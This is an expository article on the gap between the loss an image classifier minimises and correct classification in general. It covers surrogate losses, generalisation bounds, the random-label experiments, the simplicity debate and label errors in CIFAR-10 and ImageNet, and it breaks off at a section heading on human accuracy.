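# Image classification objectives and the gap between training error and classifying any image correctly

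## What a classifier is trained to do and what is wanted of it

An image classifier is a computer program that takes a digital picture and returns one name from a fixed list, such as "frog" or "container ship". Instead of writing its rules by hand, programmers collect pictures, pay people to label each with the right name, and let a computer adjust the program's internal numbers until its answers match the labels. Since 2012 the program has usually been a neural network, a long formula with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Users want it to be correct not only on the collected pictures but also on pictures nobody has labelled, perhaps taken with a different camera in a place where none of the collected pictures were taken.

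Engineers want a classifier to label any image correctly, but they cannot count its mistakes on images that do not exist yet. So they choose a score that a computer can calculate on the labelled images they have, and train the classifier to reduce it. Several substitutions separate this score from the correct classification of images in general. Each replaces the quantity people care about with one that is easier to calculate, and relies on an assumption that can fail.

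### Two collections of labelled images

Much of the research on this gap uses two datasets. The smaller one, CIFAR-10, contains 60,000 colour images of 32×32 pixels, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). Its ten classes are airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. The images come from a collection of 80 million thumbnails that researchers at MIT and NYU gathered by typing English nouns into search engines. The search terms were very unreliable as labels. Krizhevsky's team therefore paid students by the hour to go through everything found under a class name, or under a narrower term such as "cargo ship", and remove what did not belong (Krizhevsky, 2009, *Learning Multiple Layers of Features from Tiny Images*). The students kept an image if the class name was a likely answer to "What is in this picture?" and the image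 showed one prominent object. They accepted objects that were partly hidden or seen from odd viewpoints, but rejected line drawings. The team then checked every label, removed near-duplicates and picked 5,000 images of each class at random for training.

Those rules limit what a CIFAR-10 score can measure. A network can get a perfect score without being tested on a line drawing of a frog, an image with two equally prominent frogs, or a pickup truck, which the rules exclude from both "automobile" and "truck".

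ImageNet is far larger. In August 2014 it had 14,197,122 images, sorted under 21,841 concepts from WordNet, a database that groups English synonyms and arranges them from general to specific. According to *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), "a model trained on ImageNet" usually means one trained on the 2012 edition of a subset made for a yearly competition. This subset, ImageNet-1k, has 1,000 classes (120 of them dog breeds), 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. The organisers have kept the test labels secret, so most published results are for the validation images, which in effect serve as the test set.

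*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the challenge's images were labelled. The organisers entered each class name and its synonyms into several search engines, in English, Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks, then saw batches of the results beside the definition of the class and marked the images that contained it. Several workers voted on each image, and a specific class such as "Burmese cat" needed more votes than a general one such as "cat". The organisers checked 1,500 test images and found 5 wrong labels, but later re-labelling efforts have cast doubt on that error rate.

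Each ImageNet-1k image carries one label even if it shows several things. A photograph labelled "strawberry" may also contain an apple, and nothing in the photograph reveals which of them the label names. The competition therefore allowed five answers per image and counted a mistake only if all five missed:

top-5 error = (1/N) Σᵢ minⱼ d(cᵢⱼ, Cᵢ)

Here Cᵢ is the label of image i, cᵢ₁ to cᵢ₅ are the five answers, and d is 0 for a match and 1 otherwise. Top-1 accuracy is a stricter measure, the share of images whose highest-scoring class matches the given label. Russakovsky and colleagues found that, in the early competitions, the entries ranked in the same order by top-1 error as by top-5 error.

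The winning top-5 error was 28.2% in 2010. It fell to 16.4% in 2012, when a University of Toronto team entered AlexNet, a neural network with 60 million weights, and to 2.25% in 2017, after which the organisers retired the classification contest. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) lists these figures and gives a trained human's error as about 5%. The 2.25% applies only to photographs that the organisers had found by the same searches and passed through the same voting as the training photographs, so it does not establish how well computers classify images in general.

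### The chain of stand-ins

Here x is an image, y is its label, and p(k; x) is the probability that the network gives to class k on image x. The classifier's answer h(x) is the class with the highest probability. D is a probability distribution over labelled images, which specifies how often each image occurs with each label. The table is ordered from what the computer minimises to what people want.

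| Quantity | Formula | Needed to calculate it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-entropy on the training set | (1/n) Σᵢ −ln p(yᵢ; xᵢ) | n labelled training images |
| Training error | (1/n) Σᵢ 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ yᵢ] | the same n images |
| Test error | (1/m) Σⱼ 1[h(xⱼ) ≠ yⱼ] | m labelled images not used in training |
| Population risk, R(h, D) | probability that h(x) ≠ y when (x, y) comes from D | D, which nobody knows |
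| Risk under another distribution, R(h, D′) | probability that h(x) ≠ y when (x, y) comes from D′ | D′, which may not exist yet |
| Correctness on every image that has a right answer | h(x) = y*(x) for every such x, where y*(x) is the right answer | a list of all such images |

The symbol 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false, so the sums count mistakes.

### From the loss to the error

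Cross-entropy loss for a training image depends on the probability the network gave to the labelled class. The loss is 0 for a probability of 1, 0.69 for 0.5 and 4.6 for 0.01. Training makes many small changes to the weights, each in a direction that lowers the average loss on a batch of images.

Engineers would rather minimise the training error, but gradient descent, which trains a classifier by making small changes to its weights, cannot use it. A tiny change to one weight almost never changes any of the classifier's answers, so the error count stays the same and there is no slope to follow. Engineers instead minimise cross-entropy, which changes smoothly with every weight. A smooth loss used in place of the error count is called a surrogate loss.

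The loss on an image can fall even as the network's answer changes from right to wrong. Suppose a network classifies a photograph of a cat and gives probabilities of 0.40 to cat, 0.35 to dog and 0.25 to frog. Its answer is "cat", which is right, and the loss is −ln 0.40 = 0.92. If the weights change so that cat gets 0.45, dog gets 0.55 and frog gets 0, the loss falls to −ln 0.45 = 0.80, but the answer becomes "dog".

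If the loss on an image is below ln 2, about 0.69, the labelled class has more than half of the probability, so the classifier's answer must match the label. The training error is therefore at most the average loss divided by ln 2, and an average loss of 0.07 caps it at about 10%. A low training error does not limit the loss in the same way. With 1,000 classes, a correct answer can have a loss of nearly ln 1,000, or 6.9. A network that already labels every training image correctly can also keep lowering its loss for a long time by moving the probabilities of the labelled classes closer to 1.

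With unlimited data the case for cross-entropy gets much better. Let π(k; x) be the probability, under D, that image x carries label k. The expected loss on x then splits into two parts:

−Σₖ π(k; x) ln p(k; x) = −Σₖ π(k; x) ln π(k; x) + Σₖ π(k; x) ln [π(k; x) / p(k; x)]

The sum that contains only π does not depend on the network. The sum with the ratio π/p is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative and is zero only if p equals π. So if the network is flexible enough and training finds the minimum, the network's probabilities equal the true ones. Picking the most probable class then gives the Bayes optimal classifier, which has the lowest population risk of any classifier. That risk may not be zero. If 70% of the thumbnails that look exactly like x carry the label "cat" and 30% carry "dog", the best answer is "cat", which is wrong 30% of the time.

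A classifier whose expected loss is close to the minimum also has a risk close to the best possible. If its expected loss exceeds the minimum by Δ, its risk exceeds the best possible risk by at most √(2Δ). This follows from Pinsker's inequality, a standard bound on how far apart two distributions with a small divergence can be. The bound is loose, at 10 percentage points for Δ = 0.005, but it shrinks to zero with Δ. These results hold only under D, because the expected loss weights each image by how often D produces it. The network can return any probabilities on an image that D never produces without changing its expected loss.

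### From the test images to the population

Inferring the population risk from a finite set of images usually starts with the i.i.d. assumption that the images at hand and the images to come are independent draws from the same distribution D. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, call this a substantial assumption about the uniformity of nature. It is nearly true between the training and test sets of CIFAR-10, because Krizhevsky split the images at random. It is a little less secure for ImageNet-1k, since the organisers took the training images from the existing database and collected the validation and test images separately, by the same procedure. In both cases D is a peculiar distribution, made up of photographs that ranked high in certain web searches in certain years and then got past the people checking them.

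Grant the assumption, and suppose that an engineer finishes training, freezes the network and only then opens the test set. Each test image now works like the toss of a biased coin that comes up "wrong" with probability R(h, D). Hoeffding's inequality, a general result on averages of independent bounded quantities, gives

P(|test error − R(h, D)| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2mε²)

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and m to 50,000 gives ε = √(ln 40 / 100,000), or about 0.0061. With 95% confidence, the test error on a set the size of ImageNet-1k's validation set is therefore within about 0.6 percentage points of the population risk. For the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, the margin is 1.4 points. The bound holds for any D and for a network of any size, which is largely why researchers trust held-out test sets so much.

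Hoeffding's inequality requires a classifier chosen without looking at the test images. Training images fail this condition because empirical risk minimisation (ERM) chooses the classifier with the lowest average loss on those same images. For example, if 1,000 fair coins are tossed ten times each, the chance that at least one lands heads every time is about 62%. Anyone who picks that coin and estimates its bias from the same ten tosses will be badly wrong, even though Hoeffding's inequality holds for each coin separately.

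ERM needs a stronger property, uniform convergence. The training error has to be close to the population risk for all the classifiers in the model class at the same time, where the model class H is the set of classifiers that training can choose from. More exactly: for any ε and δ there must be a sample size n such that, whatever D is, with probability at least 1 − δ no classifier in H has a training error more than ε away from its population risk. Suppose that this holds, let ĥ be the classifier with the lowest training error, and let h* be the one in H with the lowest population risk. Then

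R(ĥ, D) ≤ training error of ĥ + ε ≤ training error of h* + ε ≤ R(h*, D) + 2ε

The middle step follows from the definition of ERM, with the error count as the loss. The outer steps use uniform convergence, once for each classifier.

This theory comes from Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, who joined the Institute of Control Sciences in Moscow in the early 1960s. The institute's biographical page, *Vladimir N. Vapnik*, dates their joint work on a pattern-recognition method to 1962–1971. In *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities*, Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971) start from Bernoulli's theorem, by which the frequency of a single event approaches its probability over many trials. They then ask when one sample is enough to estimate the probabilities of a whole class of events at once. For a classifier h, the event is that h gets an image wrong.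 They had drafted the results by July 1966 and announced them in a short note in 1968. *In hindsight* (Bottou, 2013) presents this note as their first description of the foundations of statistical learning theory. In *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*, Vapnik (1991) set out empirical risk minimisation (ERM) as one of two general principles of learning and tried both on recognising zip codes. The other principle, structural risk minimisation, adds a penalty for the complexity of the class that a classifier comes from.

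Whether uniform convergence holds depends on the capacity of the model class, which is roughly its ability to fit any labels. When there are two labels, the standard measure of capacity is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane have dimension three, because they can separate three suitably placed points in all eight ways but cannot separate any four points in all sixteen. The central theorem, as Sterkenburg and colleagues state it, is that uniform convergence holds for every class of finite capacity and fails for every class of infinite capacity, with smaller capacity giving a tighter guarantee. However, a class of small capacity may not contain a good classifier. If even the best straight line classifies poorly, ERM will reliably find a poor classifier.

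For a finite model class H, applying Hoeffding's inequality to each classifier and adding up the failure probabilities gives ε = √(ln(2|H|/δ) / (2n)), where |H| is the number of classifiers. For a million classifiers and 50,000 images, ε is 1.3 percentage points, about double the margin for a single classifier. AlexNet has sixty million weights of 32 bits each, which allow 2 to the power 1.92 billion settings, so with 1,281,167 training images ε is about 23. The gap between two error rates cannot exceed 1, so this bound gives no information. Sharper capacity measures do not solve the problem for networks of this kind, which can fit even randomly assigned labels.

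The classical theory therefore cannot explain why such a network does well on new images. The network's test error still estimates its population risk to within 0.6 points, because the accuracy of that estimate does not depend on the network's capacity.

### Images that the distribution never produces

A good estimate of R(h, D) leaves open what happens elsewhere. Digital images of a given size are finite in number, so the population risk is a sum:

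R(h, D) = Σₓ D(x) · P(h(x) ≠ y, given x)

where D(x) is the probability of drawing image x. If D(x) is zero, x contributes nothing, whatever the classifier answers. Take an excellent classifier h and build another one, g, that agrees with h on every image D can produce and answers "frog" on all the rest. The risks R(g, D) and R(h, D) are equal. Their training and test errors are equal too, and more data from D, in any quantity, will never separate them. Now let D′ be a distribution that draws half of its images from outside the reach of D, and let one in ten of those outside images show a frog. Then g is wrong on at least 45% of D′, while nothing prevents h from being right on nearly all of it.

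Sterkenburg and colleagues similarly point out that any number of classifiers fit a finite sample perfectly but differ on unseen instances. This difficulty eases as the sample grows, at least for a class of finite capacity, but the difficulty with images outside D remains however large the sample is.

Rare images raise nearly the same problem. If a group of images has total probability q under D, changing every answer on that group moves the population risk by at most q. A type of photograph that makes up one image in a thousand can therefore shift the risk by at most 0.1 percentage points, well within the margin of error of a 50,000-image test set, but a user who meets mostly that type of photograph would notice the change at once. In general, R(h, D) and R(h, D′) differ by no more than the total variation distance between D and D′, which is the largest difference in the probabilities they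 give to any one set of labelled images. When D and D′ have no images in common, that distance is 1 and the bound gives no information about R(h, D′).

Nobody trains a classifier like g in practice. A real network computes all of its answers with the same weights, and weights that recognize frogs in search-engine photographs may well recognize them in drawings. But low loss on D does not guarantee this. Correct answers on drawings depend on the network's design and on how training happens to choose among the classifiers that fit D. Low loss on D is therefore not a sufficient reason to expect trained networks to succeed outside D, but it does not imply that they will fail either, so their performance there has to be measured by experiment.

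The objective in the last row of the table is to classify correctly every image that has a right answer. It is limited to those images because nearly all possible images look like coloured static, which has no right answer among a thousand kinds of object. Many ImageNet networks take in pictures of 224×224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 150,528 values with 256 levels each, which allows about 10 to the power 362,500 possible images. Even at the thumbnail size of CIFAR-10 there are about 10 to the power 7,400. An image has a right answer, roughly, if people who know the classes and look carefully would give it the same label. The boundary of this set is vague, and some disputes over ImageNet labels are about where it lies.

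Even so, the set is enormous. Changing each colour value in a single clear photograph of a frog by at most one level up or down yields about 10 to the power 71,800 images, all of which look like the same photograph to a human. Classifying every image in the set correctly is a worst-case requirement, which a single wrong answer breaks, while test error is an average. A classifier that made no mistakes on 50,000 test images could still, at 95% confidence, have a population risk of 0.006%, or about one wrong answer in every 17,000 images drawn from D.

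## Zero training error on random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained standard image networks on random labels. The training error fell to zero even though the labels had no relation to the images. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, this result ended the hope that gradient descent on natural images would fail to fit random labels, however large the network's capacity.

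### The experiment

The team prepared six versions of its data:

- True labels: the original dataset.
- Partially corrupted labels: each image has probability p of getting a random class in place of its label.
- Random labels: every label is random.
- Shuffled pixels: one rearrangement of the pixel positions, the same for all training and test images.
- Random pixels: a different rearrangement for each image.
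- Gaussian: random noise instead of images, with the mean and variance of the originals.

For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues used small versions of AlexNet and of Inception, a later convolutional network (one that slides the same small filters across the whole image). They also used multilayer perceptrons, which treat an image as a plain list of numbers. Each network had between 1.2 and 1.7 million weights, and there were 50,000 training images. They trained the networks with stochastic gradient descent (gradient descent on small batches), using a step size that started at 0.1 for Inception and 0.01 for the others and shrank by 5% after every pass through the data. They kept these settings when they switched to random labels. Each image kept the same random label throughout training, which made memorising possible.

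These are the CIFAR-10 accuracies, in per cent, without any of the usual measures against memorising:

| Network | Training, true labels | Test, true labels | Training, random labels | Test, random labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inception | 100 | 85.75 | 100 | 9.78 |
| AlexNet | 100 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Perceptron, three hidden layers | 100 | 52.39 | 100 | 10.48 |
| Perceptron, one hidden layer | 100 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

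Guessing among ten classes gives 10%. With true labels and random cropping of the training images, Inception's test accuracy rose to about 89%.

On ImageNet, a larger network, Inception V3, fitted 95.20% of more than a million random labels from 1,000 classes, and its test accuracy was 0.11%. When the same architecture was trained on true labels with the usual safeguards against overfitting, its training accuracy was 92.18% and its test accuracy was 77.84%. Choosing between the two networks by training error would therefore select the one trained on random labels.

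With random labels, the loss took longer to start falling, but then it fell quickly, and total training time grew only by a small factor. Networks started fitting random pixels and Gaussian noise sooner than they started fitting real photographs with random labels. Zhang and colleagues suggest that noise images differ more from each other than two photographs of cats do, which makes it easier to give them different labels. When only some labels were corrupted, the networks still reached zero training error however many were corrupted, while test error rose steadily towards 90% as the proportion increased. The networks memorised the wrong labels while still learning from the correct ones.

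The usual way to discourage memorising is to add regularisers to training. Weight decay penalises large weights, dropout switches off random parts of the network during training, and data augmentation crops, flips or recolours the images. With weight decay, Inception still fitted every random CIFAR-10 label, though AlexNet failed to converge. On ImageNet, Inception V3 with weight decay and dropout fitted 91.18% of the random labels. With true labels, switching off all the regularisers cut its test accuracy from 77.84% to 59.80%, which is still about 600 times better than guessing. Regularisers, especially augmentation, therefore improve test accuracy, but they don't prevent memorising or explain why the networks generalise.

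### Capacity bounds that no longer bound anything

Both Inception runs in the table used the same architecture, images, optimiser and settings, and both reached zero training error. The generalisation gap was 14 percentage points with true labels and 90 with random ones. No quantity that is the same for both runs can explain this difference. Uniform stability measures the most that a learning algorithm's result can change when one training example changes. It does not depend on how the images are labelled, so it cannot be the explanation.

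Capacity fails too. Rademacher complexity is a measure of capacity that closely resembles the experiment. For a problem with two classes, toss a coin for each image to get a label σᵢ of +1 or −1, and see how well the best classifier in the model class H can match the tosses:

Rad(H) = average over coin tosses of maxₕ (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ h(xᵢ)

The value is 1 if H can fit every sequence of tosses. The random-label runs suggest that it is close to 1 for these networks. If so, the standard bound on the generalisation gap is about 1 or more and gives no information.

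Zhang and colleagues measured 0% training error on random labels. Sterkenburg and colleagues explain why this result rules out the possibility that gradient descent has low effective capacity because it reaches only a small part of what the architecture can express. If the reachable classifiers had low capacity, training error would have to stay near the population risk, which is 90% for random labels from ten classes.

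They also proved that memorising takes surprisingly few weights. A two-layer network with 2n + d weights can give any labels at all to n distinct images of d values each. It computes

c(x) = Σⱼ wⱼ max(a·x − bⱼ, 0)

where a holds d numbers and there are n thresholds bⱼ and n weights wⱼ. Choose a so that a·x is different for every image, and number the images in increasing order of that value, t₁ < t₂ < … < tₙ. Then place one threshold just below each value: b₁ < t₁ < b₂ < t₂, and so on. Image 1 exceeds only the first threshold, so its output depends on w₁ alone, and some value of w₁ gives the right label. Image 2 exceeds two thresholds, but w₁ is already fixed, so w₂ can be chosen to fit it. The same step works for every later image. For CIFAR-10, with 3,072 colour values per image and the classes coded as the numbers 0 to 9, this takes 103,072 weights, less than a tenth of the smallest network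 in the table.

Kawaguchi, Kaelbling and Bengio (2017), in *Generalization in Deep Learning*, reply that none of this contradicts learning theory, because low capacity is sufficient for a small gap but not necessary. The theorems that prove it necessary do so for a worst-case distribution, which the distribution of real photographs need not resemble. They add that the guarantee from held-out images holds even after a long search among networks. With 10,000 held-out images and a billion candidate networks, their formula bounds the population risk of every candidate at 6.9 percentage points above its held-out error, with 90% confidence, as long as the list of candidates did not depend on those images.

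### Which perfect fit does training pick?

Interpolation means fitting the training labels perfectly, and researchers call it benign when test error is also low. ERM cannot explain benign interpolation by itself, because many different networks have zero training error and ERM gives no reason to prefer one over another.

Zhang and colleagues worked out which solution gradient descent finds for linear models. The rows of a matrix X are n images with d features each, where d is larger than n, and the weights w must satisfy Xw = y, where y holds the labels. If no image is a weighted sum of the others, there are infinitely many solutions. Gradient descent starts from w = 0 and only adds multiples of training images, so w is always a weighted sum of those images. Exactly one solution has that form. Every other solution equals this one plus a vector at right angles to all the training images, which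 makes it longer. Gradient descent therefore finds the solution with the smallest norm (length), even though the loss has no term that penalises a large norm, and this effect is called implicit regularisation.

Exact fitting of this kind can work very well. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, a version with a richer set of features had a test error of 1.2%. When the team first passed the images through a wavelet transform, the error halved to 0.6%, but the norm of the solution rose from about 220 to 390. The comparison is loose because the two norms belong to different descriptions of the images, but it is some evidence against the idea that a small norm makes a classifier generalise. Zhang and colleagues say a small norm is only a very small part of the explanation.

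Sterkenburg and colleagues recount how Belkin and co-workers drew attention in 2019 to what is now called double descent. As a model grows, its test error falls, then rises until the model is just large enough to fit all the training labels, then falls again, sometimes below its earlier minimum. A linear model with exactly as many weights as training examples usually has only one perfect fit, and fitting the wrong labels distorts it. A larger model has many perfect fits, including some whose weights have smaller norms.

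Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, gives a similar explanation, reproduces the curve with a linear model, and traces the curve to work from 1989. Curth and colleagues argued in 2023 that for several kinds of model the curve has the classical U-shape if the horizontal axis counts effective parameters instead of nominal ones. According to Sterkenburg and colleagues, Curth and colleagues did not address deep networks.

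A perfect fit can be harmful. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) distinguishes benign overfitting from tempered overfitting, where fitting the noise clearly hurts but the predictions remain roughly right, and from catastrophic overfitting, which occurs at the peak of double descent. The CIFAR-10 runs with partially corrupted labels look tempered. If noise gives even the best possible classifier a population risk of q, a network with zero training error has a generalisation gap of at least q, however much data it is trained on, so no theory can guarantee a smaller gap.

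### The dispute over simplicity

Most explanations of benign interpolation end with a claim that training prefers simple classifiers among those that fit. Wilson goes furthest, arguing that deep learning "never did" require anyone to rethink generalisation. He points out that a Gaussian process, an older statistical method, reproduces the results with partially corrupted labels. He also thinks that a decades-old inequality already covers the networks. Before looking at the data, give every classifier h in a countable class a weight P(h), with the weights adding up to 1. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

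R(h, D) ≤ training error of h + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n))

for all h at once. If shorter descriptions get larger weights, then ln(1/P(h)) is roughly the number of bits in the compressed network times ln 2.

This bound does distinguish true labels from random ones. Storing 50,000 random labels from ten classes takes about 166,000 bits, and no code can shorten most such sequences. With δ = 0.05, the square root is then 1.07, so the bound gives no information. To bring it down to 0.10, the network would have to compress to about 1,400 bits, which is very few for a network with millions of weights. Still, Wilson cites a 2022 result by Lotfi and colleagues, who used a refined bound of this family to cap the CIFAR-10 error of such a network at 16.6%, with 95% confidence.

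Sterkenburg and colleagues object to this style of explanation. In the classical theory, simplicity is a property of the model class, and a theorem connects low capacity with a small gap under every distribution. The newer accounts call a single classifier simple because it has a low norm or a short description, and Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem for that. They doubt there will be one, because a single classifier's simplicity depends on the language used to describe it. A classifier that is short in one code can be long in another. Counting parameters is not a reliable measure of simplicity either, since the curves sin(αx) have a single parameter α but, as a class, infinite Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension. Compression bounds are tight only if the classifiers that fit the data are short under the chosen weights, which is an assumption about the data.

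The two sides seem to me closer than their titles suggest.

Wilson's inequality is a theorem and can certify an individual trained network. But compressibility can be checked only after training, whereas low capacity can be checked before anyone collects data. The inequality also does not explain why networks trained on photographs turn out to be compressible, which is the question Sterkenburg and colleagues are pressing. Wilson calls it an open question why larger networks seem to have a stronger bias towards compressible solutions.

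Batterman and Woodward (2025), in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, look for the answer in the images. As Sterkenburg and colleagues summarise it, real photographs have a very particular statistical structure, with correlations among many pixels and regularities that recur across scales, and deep networks are good at exploiting it. Sterkenburg and colleagues regard this explanation as something of a retreat, since it replaces a general principle with an assumption about one domain, though that matters little for image classifiers. They also suggest that people introduce some of the simple patterns when they assemble a dataset, which is consistent with CIFAR-10's rule of one prominent object per image.

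Gradient descent may matter less for generalisation than accounts of implicit regularisation imply. Wilson cites experiments in which Chiang and colleagues drew weights at random until a draw fitted the data, and these networks generalised about as well as trained ones. *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry* (2025) cites similar evidence and calls for a theory of generalisation based on the model alone.

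*Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) considers a learner that picks uniformly at random from all weight settings of a large network that fit the data. Suppose that a small network of width w and depth d could produce the labels. A large network of width W and depth D can compute the same function with a huge number of weight settings, because once the surplus units have biases negative enough to keep them at zero, the weights leading out of them can take any value. Bad networks rarely fit the data, since one with population risk t fits n independent examples with probability at most e^(−tn). With enough data, the settings that match the small network outweigh the bad ones, and the risk of a random pick is at most about wdWD/n, leaving out logarithms and a factor that grows with the number of pixels.

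The result extends only weakly to corrupted labels. If a share ε of the labels is wrong, the bound levels off at around Wε, which for a network 512 units wide exceeds 1 once 0.2% of the labels are wrong. Madhow and Wang also acknowledge that their learning rule is unrealistic. The result again relies on an assumption about the data, namely that a small network explains the labels. But the architecture determines what counts as small, so a theorist cannot pick a convenient code afterwards, which partly answers the complaint about language.

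All these accounts concern generalisation from training images to new images from the same distribution D. The test set measures this, and the memorising networks' accuracy of 9.78% on it showed that they had not generalised. Every bound above limits R(h, D) only for the D that produced the training images, so the bounds, like test error, don't establish how a network performs on images from outside D. A preference for simplicity doesn't ensure good performance there either, because the simplest rule that fits the training images may be a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but isn't what makes the label correct.

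## What counts as a correct ImageNet label

Training error and test error count disagreements with the given labels, so they measure correctness only if the labels are correct. Many labels in ImageNet-1k are incorrect. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) rejected about 12% of the validation labels and gave a third of the images more than one label.

### How a search term became a label

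Each image in ImageNet got its label from the search term used to find it, as *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2020) explains. A photograph that a search engine returned for "whippet" or "whippet dog" could enter the dataset only as a whippet. Crowd workers could only confirm or reject that label. They were instructed to ignore any other objects and were not told what the other 999 classes were. A worker who does not know that "feather boa" is also a class may well accept a boa as a "quill". *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) reports a boa with that label in the validation set, along with a school bus labelled "passenger car".

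When a photograph shows several classes, the label may not be the most prominent one. *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) includes a photograph labeled "picket fence" in which a groom, a bow tie, a suit and a gown, all ImageNet classes, fill the foreground. A few classes are also near-duplicates, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses", or "laptop" and "notebook".

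*When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) reports that 797 validation images also occur in the training set, pixel for pixel, each with a different label. This is apparently because the organisers had removed duplicates only within each class. Vasudevan's team could look up all the valid labels for 331 of the training copies, and the training label was among them in 219 cases. So in many cases the labelling procedure gave the same picture two different labels that were both right.

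To measure how common such problems are, Tsipras and colleagues took 10,000 validation images, ten from each class. For each image they collected about 14 candidate labels, made up of the original label and the top predictions of ten networks. Workers first judged each candidate alone, as in the original procedure. For nearly 40% of the images, they accepted some other label at least as often as the original. New workers then saw the most likely candidates side by side and picked one label for each object and one for the main object. They found objects from more than one class in 2,156 images. In 650 of those, most workers chose a main object other than the labelled one.

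The networks' top-1 accuracy was roughly 10 points lower on images with several objects, but the difference almost vanished when the label of any object in the image counted as correct. The networks also named the labelled object much more often than they would have by choosing among the objects at random, even where people saw a different main object. Tsipras and colleagues give the example of the pickelhaube, a spiked German helmet. Images labelled "pickelhaube" often show a military uniform as well, but images labelled "military uniform" seldom show the helmet, so a network can learn that when both appear, the label is probably "pickelhaube".

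### Corrections from 2020 to 2022

Beyer and colleagues relabelled the whole validation set. They started with label proposals from nineteen networks and looked for a smaller group that still proposed nearly every valid label, using 256 images labelled by five computer vision experts as a check. A group of six networks proposed 97.1% of the experts' labels. Where the networks all agreed with the original label, the team kept it. For the other 24,889 images, five raters judged up to eight candidates at a time and answered "yes" or "no" only if they were 95% sure. A statistical model then combined the answers, adjusting for each rater's error rate and, for animals, counting the original label as a sixth vote. The resulting "reassessed labels" (ReaL) give 46,837 images at least one valid label. The other 3,163 images have none and do not count towards accuracy.

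By this standard the original labels were right 90.02% of the time. Two networks already scored slightly higher, at 90.55% and 90.54%. Gains on the original labels had also started to produce smaller gains on ReaL. From AlexNet to ResNet-50, a standard network from 2015, accuracy rose by about 20 points on both sets of labels. From ResNet-50 to the best single network of 2020, it rose by 12.3 points on the original labels and 7.6 on ReaL. Part of this slowdown is because ResNet-50 already scored 82.9% on ReaL, which left less room to improve. Over that second period, error fell by 51% on the original labels and 45% on ReaL.

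Beyer and colleagues also tested whether networks had learned the labelling procedure by comparing them with a hypothetical oracle that picks at random from an image's valid labels. For images labelled "desktop computer", which usually also show a monitor and a keyboard, the oracle would match that label 29.9% of the time, while two of the strongest networks matched it 71.1% of the time. Across 253 ambiguous classes, the best networks beat the oracle fairly consistently. A person who always named the most prominent object might also beat the oracle, but the pickelhaube images suggest that prominence is not the whole explanation.

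A network minimises cross-entropy by matching the frequencies of the labels, including systematic mistakes. A network that reproduces these mistakes therefore has a lower population risk, measured against D's labels, than one that gives the right answers.

The training labels came from the same procedure, so Beyer and colleagues tried to repair the training too. They divided the training images into ten parts, trained a strong network on nine of them, and removed the images in the tenth whose labels differed from the network's predictions. They repeated this for each part, which left about 90% of the images. They also replaced the usual loss, which requires the class probabilities to sum to 1, with a separate yes-or-no loss for each class. With both changes, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained for 900 passes through the data rose from 75.9% to 78.5% on the original labels and from 81.6% to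 84.1% on ReaL.

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for plain errors. Their method uses a network's probabilities to estimate how many images of each class carry the label of another. It then flags that number of images, starting with those where the probability of another class most exceeds that of the label. It flagged 5,440 ImageNet validation images, and five crowd workers checked each one. For 2,916 images, or 5.83% of the whole set, fewer than three workers upheld the original label. This is a lower bound, because nobody checked the unflagged images. The organisers' own check had suggested an error rate of 0.33%. On CIFAR-10, whose labels had been checked more closely, the same method led to only 54 confirmed errors in 10,000 test images.

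Correcting the errors left the ranking of networks on the full validation set unchanged. But on the mislabelled images alone, larger networks predicted the wrong labels more often and the corrected labels less often than smaller ones did. Northcutt and colleagues estimate that the smaller ResNet-18 would outperform ResNet-50 on corrected labels if the prevalence of mislabelled images rose by just 6%. They distinguish this from ordinary overfitting because the larger networks do generalise better to new images, which includes predicting the wrong labels some of those images carry.

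By 2022 the best networks scored about 90% on the original labels. Vasudevan and colleagues manually reviewed the mistakes of one of them, ViT-3B, which has three billion weights. It made 676 apparent mistakes on 20,000 validation images for which Shankar's team had listed all the valid labels. A panel of five researchers studied the class definitions, compared each image with others of its class and discussed the cases they disagreed on. In one case, the network had labelled a yellow car as "taxi cab", though nothing but its colour suggested a taxi. The panel identified the city from a bridge in the background and found that its taxis were the same model and had the same style of licence plate.

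The panel threw out 298 of the 676 mistakes, or 44%, because the answer was correct or unclear or the label was bad. It rated 155 of the remaining 378 as major, meaning that anyone who understood the classes would find the answer obviously wrong, such as "jigsaw puzzle" for a tray of dough. In most of the 378, the network confused similar things, such as two breeds of dog, but the panel blamed about 14% on misleading surroundings, as when the network answered "desktop computer" for a desk with a screen and a mouse but no computer. A second network, Greedy Soups, gave 198 new answers that needed review, and 92 of them were also correct or had a bad label. It had 249 mistakes left, about 36% of them major.

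The panel reviewed only images that at least one of these networks seemed to get wrong, so it would not have seen any image whose wrong label every network also predicted. Some such images probably exist, given what Northcutt and colleagues found about large networks.

### How well trained people do
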